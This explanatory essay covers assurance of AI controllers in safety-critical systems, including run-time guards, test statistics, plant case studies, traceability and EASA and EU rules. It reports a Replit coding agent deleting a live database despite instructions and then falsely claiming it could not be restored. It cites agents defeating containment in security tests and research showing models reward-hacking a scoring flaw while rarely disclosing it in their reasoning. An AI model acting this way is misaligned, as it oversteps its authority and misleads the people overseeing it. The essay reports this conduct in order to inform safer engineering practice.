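A system can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The paper distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no limit at that moment, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep the system within its limits. The guard has to switch before the system leaves the safe set.

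Suppose that water above 60 °C damages the pumps, and that at the AI's lowest permitted speed it warms by at most 2 °C a minute. The monitor takes up to one minute to detect a problem, the pumps take two minutes to speed up, and the water keeps warming for another minute. With a thermometer accurate to within 1 °C, the highest safe switching temperature is

60 − (2 × 4) − 1 = 51 °C

A guard set to switch at 59 °C could let the water reach 68 °C, even if it detected the problem and responded correctly. A monitor that took only six seconds to react would allow a switching temperature of almost 53 °C and leave the AI in control more of the time. ASTM requires designers to account for every such delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

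The guard also needs a lower temperature threshold for handing control back to the AI. Without one, it might switch to the existing controller at 51 °C, return to the AI at 50.9 °C and keep switching back and forth. ASTM calls this chattering and advises designers to prevent it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, a guard that normally supervises a human pilot, rescued an F-16 in May 2016. The student flying it lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds, despite automatic warnings and three radio calls from the instructor. The guard then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It had been falling at more than 900 feet a second, so another three or four seconds of delay could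 have caused a crash.

This rescue shows how a narrow task makes a safeguard practical, though one case does not give a success rate. The system only had to predict a collision with the ground and perform one recovery manoeuvre, not judge whether the student was flying well. ASTM notes that such systems wait until impact is imminent because pilots sometimes need to fly low on purpose.

### How a guard shortens the test

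Let *q* be the rate at which the pump AI issues damaging commands and *m* the share of those commands that the limiter misses. The rate at which the plant carries them out is

q × m

If the limiter stops at least 99 in 100 damaging commands, *m* is at most 0.01. The AI can then issue up to one damaging command in 100 decisions without exceeding the owner's limit of one in 10,000. By the 3/p rule, about 300 decisions without a damaging command would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the AI's rate is no higher than one in 100. At 20 decisions a day, the test takes 15 days instead of the 1,500 needed without a limiter.

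A damaging command counts as a failure in this test even if the limiter blocks it. The engineers need a way to recognize damaging commands without relying on the limiter's log, which would omit any that the limiter missed. A test designed in advance to allow one failure would take about 474 decisions, or 24 days.

The shorter test is valid only if the 99% figure holds for the mistakes this AI makes. Engineers might test the limiter with random extreme speeds and find that it blocks them all. But the AI may rarely choose an extreme speed, and its typical mistake might be a speed that is normal in spring but too low in a heatwave, which a simple range check would allow. The table shows how this and other problems would change the result.

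| Situation | Damaging commands carried out per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|
| The AI issues 1 in 100 and the limiter stops 99% | 1 |
| The limiter stops only 60% of this AI's damaging commands | 40 |
| In a heatwave, the AI issues 1 in 10 and the limiter still stops 99% | 10 |
| A shared sensor fault defeats both the AI and the limiter once in 1,000 decisions | 10 from the fault, plus up to 1 from other causes |

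The heatwave matters because a 15-day test covers only about 4% of a year and may include no hot weather. The owner could let the AI run only in weather already tested and use the existing controller in all other weather.

The shared fault is more serious because the 15-day test would probably miss it. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 decisions has a 74% chance of not appearing in 300. If the AI and the limiter read the same frozen thermometer, its reading may lead the AI to choose a low speed and the limiter to approve it. A second thermometer of the same make may not be enough. GURU cites work by Liu and Ma on digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults common to every identical copy and the established defence is design diversity. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends different algorithms or types of sensor to reduce shared failures. For the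 pumps, the limiter could use a separate thermometer and a flow meter that the AI does not read.

The owner also has to combine the evidence for the AI and the limiter. An owner who is 95% confident in each claim may be only 90% confident that both are true, because either could be wrong. Raising confidence in each to 97.5% would restore at least 95% confidence in both together. The AI would then need about 370 clean decisions, which would take a little over 18 days. The limiter would need to stop about 370 realistic damaging commands in a row, unless engineers could show by analysis that it would stop them.

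Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers do not need to verify a guard's safety again when the main controller changes. This is true if the guard blocks every unsafe command, whatever its source. It is not necessarily true for a limiter with a measured success rate of 99%, because a new version of the AI may make different mistakes. So the pump engineers should recheck the limiter against the new version's errors after an update.

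### Minimizing trust in the AI or assuring it directly

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to guard the AI with simpler components, an approach they call the "dependability perspective". They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, in which assurance comes from how developers build, analyse, test and restrict the AI itself. They consider both worthwhile and place most practical designs between the two.

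In the pump calculation, if the owner assumes that every command from the AI could be damaging, the limiter has to stop 9,999 in 10,000. Without a limiter, the AI has to meet the one-in-10,000 limit alone, and supporting that claim takes 30,000 clean decisions. The 15-day test falls between these two cases because it relies on a modest claim about the AI and another about the limiter.

The dependability approach works best when a conventional instrument can measure the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays in a defined area. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft reaches the boundary, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Thermometers and flow meters can do much the same job for the pumps.

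A self-driving car is harder to guard because the danger depends on what is around it. A conventional program can check whether a planned movement would hit a pedestrian, but only if the pedestrian appears in the car's model of its surroundings, which AI usually builds. The sensors of an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018 had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her as a vehicle, then as an unspecified object, then as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. An action guard that used the same model would have had the same wrong information.

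Giving the guard its own AI perception would add diversity, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it is not feasible to validate that two such systems fail independently. Some scenes are hard to interpret and may cause both to fail. A simple emergency braking system is easier to assure, but it can brake abruptly and does not deal with every type of accident.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining guards in layers, as nuclear plants do. A plant's operational controls manage normal running, a limitation system intervenes if the plant nears the edge of its safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns less frequent. A car could similarly use an AI safety system to avoid most emergencies and keep a conventional braking system as the final guard.

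They also propose changing the job to make it easier to guard. A driverless shuttle on its own track, for example, does not need to recognize cyclists. An engineering team can often change the job at much lower cost than improving the AI, such as by fencing off a robot arm instead of teaching it to recognize people.

### Learned controllers in working plants

In 2022, the Japanese control-systems company Yokogawa and the chemicals company JSR tested a reinforcement-learning controller on a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. The controller adjusted valves, a job that conventional controllers had not been able to automate. It had to maintain the right liquid level and product quality while using as much waste heat as possible.

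According to Yokogawa (2022), the engineers first trained the AI on a simulator built from the plant's design information. They checked its choices against past records, including periods when problems had occurred, and then against live data. Experienced operators also judged its instructions. The engineers connected it to the valves only after these checks, with the plant's existing interlocks in place and a planned response to an AI malfunction. It ran for 35 days without a break, and the products met the required standards.

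In April 2022, JSR sold its elastomers business, which makes synthetic rubber, to ENEOS Corporation, and the business continued the trial as ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI controlled the column for almost a year, through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C, and that ENEOS Materials then formally adopted it. Maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control, but this saving does not apply to the whole plant.

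Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* draws on a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the customer, ENEOS Materials. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes. Before the AI took control, they spent six months reviewing its recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. Once in direct control, the AI operated within rule-based limits, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional operation. Sakura says it has run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

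If the AI acts as often as the operators did, it made about 3,400 adjustments in the 35-day trial and would make about 140,000 in four years, or fewer if the plant was shut down for part of that time. By the 3/p rule, a record with no failures would support an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,100 for the trial and 1 in 47,000 for the four years. Those bounds would apply to the AI together with its limits. They would not show how good the AI is by itself, because neither company says how often the limits or interlocks intervened. A plant owner considering the same product should ask for that number.

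Independent evidence is scarce. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, and Japan's industry ministry, METI, subsidized the trial. METI later listed the trial in a collection of case studies, but the listing is not an independent measurement of the results. The four-year record is still more informative than the original trial because it covers several summers and maintenance shutdowns.

A later project used several AI agents at Fadhili, a gas plant owned by the Saudi company Aramco. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a similar sequence, in which the companies trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to a control system with existing safety functions. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical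 that removes acidic gases, and about 5% less electricity. The companies were still evaluating the system when they published those figures.

The closest case to the pumps is the cooling trials by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane Technologies. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that the controller left a margin for errors in its predictions and handed over to the existing controller when it could find no safe action. The survey also notes that these were two live experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. The trials support the idea that a learned controller can save energy within fixed limits, but they are too small to show that it rarely issues dangerous commands.

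### Limits that did not hold

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit to build an application. He had told it not to make changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

Lemkin's instruction described a limit but did not enforce it, because the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and live databases. With that separation, an agent that misunderstands or ignores an instruction during development still cannot reach the live data.

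Pan and colleagues recommend this approach more generally. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account on a computer network. An independent gate should check each proposed action against the tools, targets and permissions authorized for the task, and the agent should have no way to change the gate. The permissions have to prevent unacceptable actions, though a written rule can still help the agent choose sensible ones.

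An enforced limit can also fail if the function changes after its assessment. Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was conventional software on the 737 MAX that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally designed it for high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. During development, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees and removed the g-force condition.

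After that change, a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate the system, and it could activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing the change to the aviation regulator. The regulator's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. False sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

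The increase in authority was one of several causes. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem quickly, and its pilot manuals did not describe the system. But the case shows why engineers have to repeat the failure analysis when a function gains authority or loses a condition. Raising the pumps' maximum speed from 90% to 100% might take a minute to configure, but it would allow commands that neither the limiter tests nor the 15-day trial had covered.

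### What limits cost

A guard reduces the AI's usefulness whenever it intervenes unnecessarily. Suppose the pump AI issues one damaging command per 1,000 decisions, and the limiter wrongly rejects 2% of safe ones. Over 1,000 decisions, or 50 days, the limiter would stop about one damaging command and 20 safe ones. Operators who saw 20 false alarms for each real one might look for ways to bypass the limiter. ASTM therefore advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate as well as a safe threshold.

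Caution also reduces the benefit. If the AI saves 10% of the pumps' electricity but the existing controller has to run them 30% of the time, the saving falls to about 7%. It could fall further if the guard prevents the AI from running the pumps on hot days, when it would have saved the most. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a related trade-off, in which simple switching rules need little computing at the moment of decision but can be more conservative than necessary.

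Some designs reduce unnecessary interventions by letting the two controllers share information. Synergistic Simplex describes an earlier system, Neural Simplex, in which the safety controller sends limited information to the complex one. Such links may be worthwhile, but engineers have to show that they do not let a fault in the AI affect the guard.

General-purpose agents are harder to limit because their function is hard to specify. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that an assessor can work out the hazards of a specific application from its function and surroundings, but has to consider everything people might ask a generic system to do. Al-Refai and colleagues add that agents can create new sequences of actions and that some actions are irreversible. An engineer who can list the speeds a pump controller may choose cannot list every sequence of commands a coding agent might run.

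Engineers can limit the agent's authority. A design-office agent could have a copy of the project files and permission to propose changes, but no way to issue a drawing or load code into a controller. These limits prevent many kinds of harm without requiring anyone to predict the agent's reasoning. They also prevent the agent from finishing some jobs alone, and its ability to do that may be the main reason for buying it.

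Even when each action is permitted, a series of actions can have a result that nobody authorized, so Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring whole sequences as well as single actions. The barriers can also fail. Pan and colleagues cite cybersecurity evaluations, run with ordinary safeguards reduced or disabled, in which agents defeated their containment or used available network connections to affect real systems. They recommend isolated test environments that limit agents' network access to approved targets.

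Restricting an agent's actions does not correct a bad calculation that an engineer accepts. For AI-generated designs, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using analysis tools or simulators as guards, since these can check a result however the AI produced it. A stress-analysis program could reject a bracket that is too weak for its specified load, but it could not detect that the AI had specified the wrong load.

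## Making decisions traceable

If an AI specifies the wrong load for a bracket, an engineer can find the error by tracing the load back to its source document. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) observes that safety-critical engineering relies on evidence linking decisions and finished work to their requirements, and that using AI does not remove the need for that evidence.

Engineers use the word "traceability" for three different things, shown here for the pumps.

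| Kind of traceability | Example | What it adds to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement links | "Keep the water below 60 °C" leads to a switching rule, its code and its test | Exposes requirements that nobody tested and functions that nobody asked for |
| Decision record | At 14:24, model version 2.3 read a water temperature of 44 °C and proposed a speed of 55% | Lets engineers reconstruct a decision and correct what went wrong |
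| Explanation | The model chooses low speeds mainly when the water thermometer reads low | May let engineers predict what the model will do in a new case |

A plant can have one of these without the others. For example, it could log every decision but never test what happens when a sensor fails, or test every requirement but be unable to investigate an incident because nobody saved the readings.

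Traceable decision logic links a recorded decision to its inputs, the rule or model version that produced it, and the requirement it serves. It does not explain how the model works internally.

### From requirement to code in aircraft software

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard that the American organization RTCA published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software meets their rules. Developers turn what the aircraft needs from the software into high-level requirements, then write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to code from without further information. If the engineers built the pump guard this way, part of the chain might look like this.

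| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Keep the cooling water below 60 °C |
| High-level software requirement | Switch to the existing controller when the water reaches 51 °C |
| Low-level requirement | Read the guard's thermometer every second and compare the value with 51 |
| Code | The lines that make the comparison and set the switch |
| Test | Supply 50.9 °C and 51.0 °C, and check the switch each time |

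Developers can follow the links down from the requirements to find any that lack code or a test, and up from the code to find any function without a requirement, which may be left over from an earlier product or added by a programmer. Some low-level requirements, such as reading the thermometer every second, come from a design choice and not from a higher-level requirement. Developers must pass these to the people who assess the safety of the whole system, because a design choice can create a hazard that nobody has considered.

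Developers also measure how much of the code their requirement-based tests execute. At software level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. At level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's result. If no test runs a piece of code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

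The chain of traceability breaks at a learned model. Suppose the pump AI contains 50,000 learned numbers. No single number implements "run faster when the load rises", so a reviewer cannot link individual numbers to requirements or identify numbers that serve no requirement. Code coverage doesn't help either, because the program that combines the inputs with the numbers is short. One test may execute nearly all of it without showing how the model would behave in a heatwave.

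The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes the same problem. It says that breaking requirements down in the conventional way may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, and that a model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training process.

### How learning assurance extends the chain

EASA addresses this problem with learning assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in the learning process. Conventional development follows a V shape, from requirements down to code and back up through testing. Learning assurance follows a W shape because developers verify the trained model, then build it into the product and verify it again. The table applies the main steps to the pumps.

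| Step | What the developer links | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The function and operating envelope to requirements for the model and its data | Choose a speed at outdoor temperatures from −5 °C to 35 °C |
| Data management | Data requirements to particular datasets | Dataset 12 must include heavy loads in hot weather |
| Training | A dataset and its settings to a trained model | Training run 118 used dataset 12 and produced version 2.3 |
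| Verification of the trained model | Performance requirements to results on separate data | Test version 2.3 on a summer absent from dataset 12 |
| Implementation | The trained model to the version that runs in service | Convert version 2.3 for the plant's computer |
| Verification in service form | Requirements to results on the real hardware | Check that the conversion did not change the speeds |

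During conversion, developers often round a model's numbers or remove some of them to make it run faster. Without a check afterwards, the tests would not apply to the model the plant runs.

These links connect a requirement to a dataset and a whole model, while DO-178C connects it to particular lines of code. If a sensor turns out to have been faulty for a month of training data, the links identify every model trained on that month's data, but not which decisions the faulty data changed. The second issue of EASA's concept paper (2024) lists people's limited understanding of a model's behaviour among the challenges its guidance has to address, and treats explanations for developers and investigators separately from explanations for the people operating the system.

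Practical experience is still limited. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies the approach to airborne collision avoidance and defines the learned component's operating envelope in more detail than other definitions for the same use. The added detail gives testers more to check but does not show that the component performs well inside the envelope.

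### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. It applies to models that learn from a set of examples, and EASA has left generative AI for later.

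The proposal is a general framework. A second one will connect it to existing aviation rules, as EASA explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but on 10 September Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it had not yet appeared. The three-month consultation on the first proposal had ended, but EASA had not yet published its responses.

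EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works from explicit rules and knowledge) and advanced automation that may operate with no person present. The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but it shows developers what EASA is likely to ask for.

The AI Act requires decision records that cover both how a high-risk AI system is developed and how it operates. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the organization using the system monitor its operation. The European Commission's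 *Recital 71* describes separate technical documentation covering the system's data, training and testing.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. For high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, the logging duty now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, it starts on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Aviation is covered separately, through an amendment to its own basic regulation.

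The pump AI would probably count as high-risk only if it were a safety component in something like the supply of electricity, heating or water. Even then, the Act does not cover a system that enters service before the start date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An owner who wants logs should therefore require them in the purchase contract.

The contract also has to specify what the logs contain, because the Act does not. The AAI Institute's *Record-keeping* advises choosing the data based on the risk assessment and the system's purpose. It also recommends unique identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that engineers can trace a model back to its data. The Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. That would be too short for the pumps, since a problem that appears only in heatwaves may take a year to recur. The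 controller makes only 7,300 decisions a year, so storing them all costs very little.

### One pump decision as a record

Suppose that on a hot July afternoon the pump AI sets the speed too low. The water warms until the guard switches control to the existing controller, and no pump is damaged. The record of the decision might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 July, 14:24:00 |
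| Sensor values | Outdoor air 31.0 °C; water 44.0 °C on the AI's thermometer and 48.5 °C on the guard's; heat load 78% of maximum |
| Model version | 2.3, from training run 118 on dataset 12 |
| Proposed speed | 55% (previous speed 60%) |
| Rules applied | Rule set 8: outdoor air from −5 °C to 35 °C; thermometers within 5 °C of each other; speed from 40% to 90%; change of at most 15 points |
| Limiter result | Accepted; 55% sent to the pumps |
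| Approver | Nobody for this decision; the shift supervisor authorized automatic control at 06:00 |
| Requirement served | Requirement 12: keep the water below 60 °C |
| What followed | Water at 51 °C on the guard's thermometer at 14:33; existing controller took over |

The entry for the approver keeps readers from thinking that a supervisor examined the 14:24 decision when the supervisor had only switched on automatic control at the start of the shift. A record with only the supervisor's name would give that impression.

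The engineers can now look for the cause.

1. They compare the command with the pumps' own speed sensors. Both show 55%, so the pumps obeyed and the fault lies earlier.
2. They run version 2.3 again on the saved readings. It proposes 55% again, so the recorded version and readings account for the command.
3. They look at the previous records. The AI's thermometer has shown exactly 44.0 °C for four decisions in a row, while the guard's has climbed to 48.5 °C. The AI's thermometer has frozen.
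4. They run the model once more with 48.5 °C in place of 44.0 °C. It proposes 75%, so the frozen reading is enough to explain the error.
5. They follow the requirement links to find out why nothing caught the frozen thermometer. The requirement says to hand over when the two thermometers differ by more than 3 °C, but rule set 8 has a limit of 5 °C. The linked test used a difference of 10 °C, which either limit would have caught, so the test passed.

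The engineers replace the thermometer, restore the 3 °C limit and add a test with a difference of 3.5 °C. They can also search the log for every other decision made under rule set 8 when the thermometers differed by 3 to 5 °C. They used the record to find the frozen thermometer, and the requirement links to find the wrong limit and the weak test, without needing to know how the model turns a temperature into a speed.

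If every reading had been correct, they would have needed to know more. The record would have led them to training run 118 and dataset 12, and they might have found that the dataset included few hot days with a heavy load. That shortage would be a plausible but unproven cause of the error. To test it, they could add such days, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears, though retraining changes other decisions too.

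Rerunning a decision is harder with a language model, because its output can vary on identical inputs and the provider may withdraw the version that was used. The record therefore has to contain the output, the full instructions and the results of any tools the model used. A component that the AI cannot alter should write this record. An agent's own account of its actions is a poor substitute for a log, as the Replit agent's false report about the deleted database shows.

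### What the logs established after the Uber crash

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the city's police chief watched the video from the car. She told a newspaper that the collision would have been difficult to avoid because Herzberg came out of the shadows. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which had access to the car's logged data, reached a different view in its 2019 report.

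| Seconds before impact | What the driving system recorded |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her, and the system labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her; the label becomes "other" and the system treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The label becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The label returns to "other", partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around her |
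| 1.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, fully in the car's path; the system identifies an emergency but holds back its response |
| 0.2 | The holding period ends; the system sounds an alert and begins to slow the car |

The timeline showed investigators that the system had detected the pedestrian, and it led them to several design decisions. Whenever the system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict where it would go. A woman walking steadily across the road could therefore look like a series of new objects. The designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

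Uber had chosen the one-second holding period to prevent violent braking for false alarms. If full braking could no longer avoid a crash after that second, the system only sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while the test system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements for the investigation, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them.

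Investigators could use the driving log to explain why the car did not brake, but they needed other records to explain why the human operator didn't. Video from inside the car and data from a streaming service showed that she had repeatedly looked down towards a phone playing a television programme. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

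The logs also helped Uber correct the software. Uber removed the holding period and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. According to Uber, when the revised software was run on the recorded sensor data, it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the changes fixed the software for this case, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle other pedestrians, because the engineers knew which case they had to fix.

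The timeline does not show why the system chose each label, because it omits the features of the scene that led to it. Investigators could still recommend useful changes, because a safe design would have handled an uncertain label.

### Three designs for a traceable AI

The engineers can choose among three broad designs for the pump AI. Each makes a different part of a decision traceable.

| Design | How it would choose a pump speed | What an engineer can trace | Main weakness |
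|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | A short formula or table learned from the data | The whole calculation | May be inaccurate with complex inputs such as images |
| Opaque model with an added explanation | A large model chooses, and a second method estimates which inputs mattered | An approximate account of the choice | The account may be wrong |
| Model proposes, rules decide | A large model suggests a speed, and explicit rules accept or reject it | Why the plant allowed the speed | The rules may omit something important |

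An interpretable model for the pumps might be

speed (%) = 30 + 0.4 × heat load (% of maximum) + 0.5 × outdoor temperature (°C)

At a load of 70% and 30 °C, the formula gives a speed of 30 + 28 + 15, or 73%. Anyone can see without running a test that a thermometer reading 10 °C too low would reduce the speed by 5 percentage points. The formula fully explains each speed and predicts it exactly in every new case, but it doesn't establish whether that speed is suitable.

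Cynthia Rudin argues for this design in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). Her main objection is that explanations added to a black box model cannot be completely faithful to it. If an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user cannot tell which cases those are. A pump controller making 20 decisions a day would produce, on average, two misleading explanations a day.

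Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful measurements and the data has been carefully prepared. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Konrad and colleagues cite separate work by Dressel and Farid in which COMPAS did no better than a model with two inputs.

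One reply is that simple types of model are not always easy to follow. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton points out that a linear formula with very many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The philosopher Alex John London gives another reply in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He argues that careful validation of a treatment's results can matter more than a theory of its mechanism, and notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. If he is right, giving up accuracy for interpretability could harm patients.

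Images are also difficult because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and others have built models that compare parts of an image with stored examples, but a user still has to judge whether two patches are alike in a way that matters.

For the pumps, much of this dispute is easy to settle because the inputs are a few physical measurements. The engineers can train both types of model and compare them on the same cases. If the formula chose correctly in 193 of the 200 recorded cases and the opaque model in 194, the difference would be no reason to prefer the opaque model. As a weaker alternative to banning black boxes where an interpretable model performs as well, Rudin suggests that anyone selling a black box should report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. A plant owner could ask any supplier for that comparison.

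If the formula did much worse, the engineers could use the opaque model to generate proposals and explicit rules to make the final decision, as the pump limiter does. Tan used this design to analyse a section of wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. He divided the work into 17 units and decided, for each one, whether to use AI and how to check its output. A language model wrote the program that generated the spar's geometry. Tan used the program in the analysis only after it passed 23 fixed checks, which it did at the first attempt. Conventional software calculated the stresses.

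The calculated stresses were favourable, but the rules Tan had set beforehand also required evidence of mesh convergence, meaning that the result stays nearly the same when the software divides the part into smaller pieces. That evidence was insufficient, so under those rules the question went to an engineer. A reviewer can trace that decision exactly without knowing why the language model wrote the program as it did.

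Tan distinguishes two ways such checks can fail. A checker can misapply its rule, or the rule can leave out part of what the engineer needs. If nobody wrote a check for access, all 23 checks could pass on a spar that a mechanic cannot reach to inspect. Approving a rule records that someone accepted it, but does not prove that it captures the requirement. Tan's case is a single demonstration that he ran himself, and he does not claim it shows that the structure is safe or that the method saves time.

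EASA allows for this design in its approach to AI tools. A tool may not need formal qualification if people or other software fully and independently verify its outputs. If anyone relies on its output in safety-related work without that verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The word "fully" matters because a program can pass every test and still contain errors. For this reason, Konrad and colleagues classify software test suites as empirical checks and distinguish them from mathematical proofs, which are decisive within their own formal system.

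### Whether written reasoning explains an answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an engineer might file that text as the explanation of a decision. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tests whether the text accurately explains how the model reached its answer.

Researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a message implying that the model had obtained the answer through unauthorized access. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned using the hint.

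When a hint in the prompt changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting an error in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the error in more than 99% of cases. In five of the six settings, it mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

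The experiment used models from early 2025 and hints that they could easily use without writing out their reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to current models or to long engineering tasks. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, published later in 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that written reasoning is a much better guide when the model cannot complete the task without it.

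Engineers should keep the model's reasoning in the log as a lead to investigate. They can often check it by changing the input it mentions. Suppose the logged reason for a 55% pump speed is a low heat load. The engineers can raise the load in the saved inputs and run the decision again. If the speed stays at 55%, the stated reason is probably wrong or incomplete.

### Approving a system that nobody fully understands

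A traceable rule can be wrong. Uber's holding period was an explicit rule that anyone in the company could have read, and it removed one of the last seconds in which the car could have slowed down. Boeing's flawed MCAS was also conventional software. Yet a learned controller ran a distillation column well for years, even though it was opaque. A plant owner who accepted every readable rule and rejected every learned model would sometimes choose the less reliable system.

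The objection is sound about performance, but traceability also affects what happens after a failure. Once investigators had found the holding period in Uber's design, engineers could remove it and know that it was gone. When a learned model makes an error, engineers can retrain and retest it, but they may never be sure they have removed the cause. A good track record is a reason to use an opaque component, and traceable rules around it make failures easier to correct.

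Konrad and colleagues argue that institutions should not wait to understand a model before approving a use of it. They accept that studying a model's internals can reveal faults that tests miss, but they call it the "open-box fallacy" to demand that such understanding decide whether anyone may deploy the model. They consider such understanding unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient because a fully understood model may still have no limits on its use and nobody responsible for it.

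Their main analogy is with human experts. A hospital lets a surgeon operate without a theory of how her brain produces each decision. It relies on her training, examinations, supervised practice and record of results, and on its power to stop her from operating. They also cite a study in which Jonas and Kording applied the methods of brain research to a simple microprocessor. Those methods did not reveal how it worked, even though the researchers had complete access to its parts.

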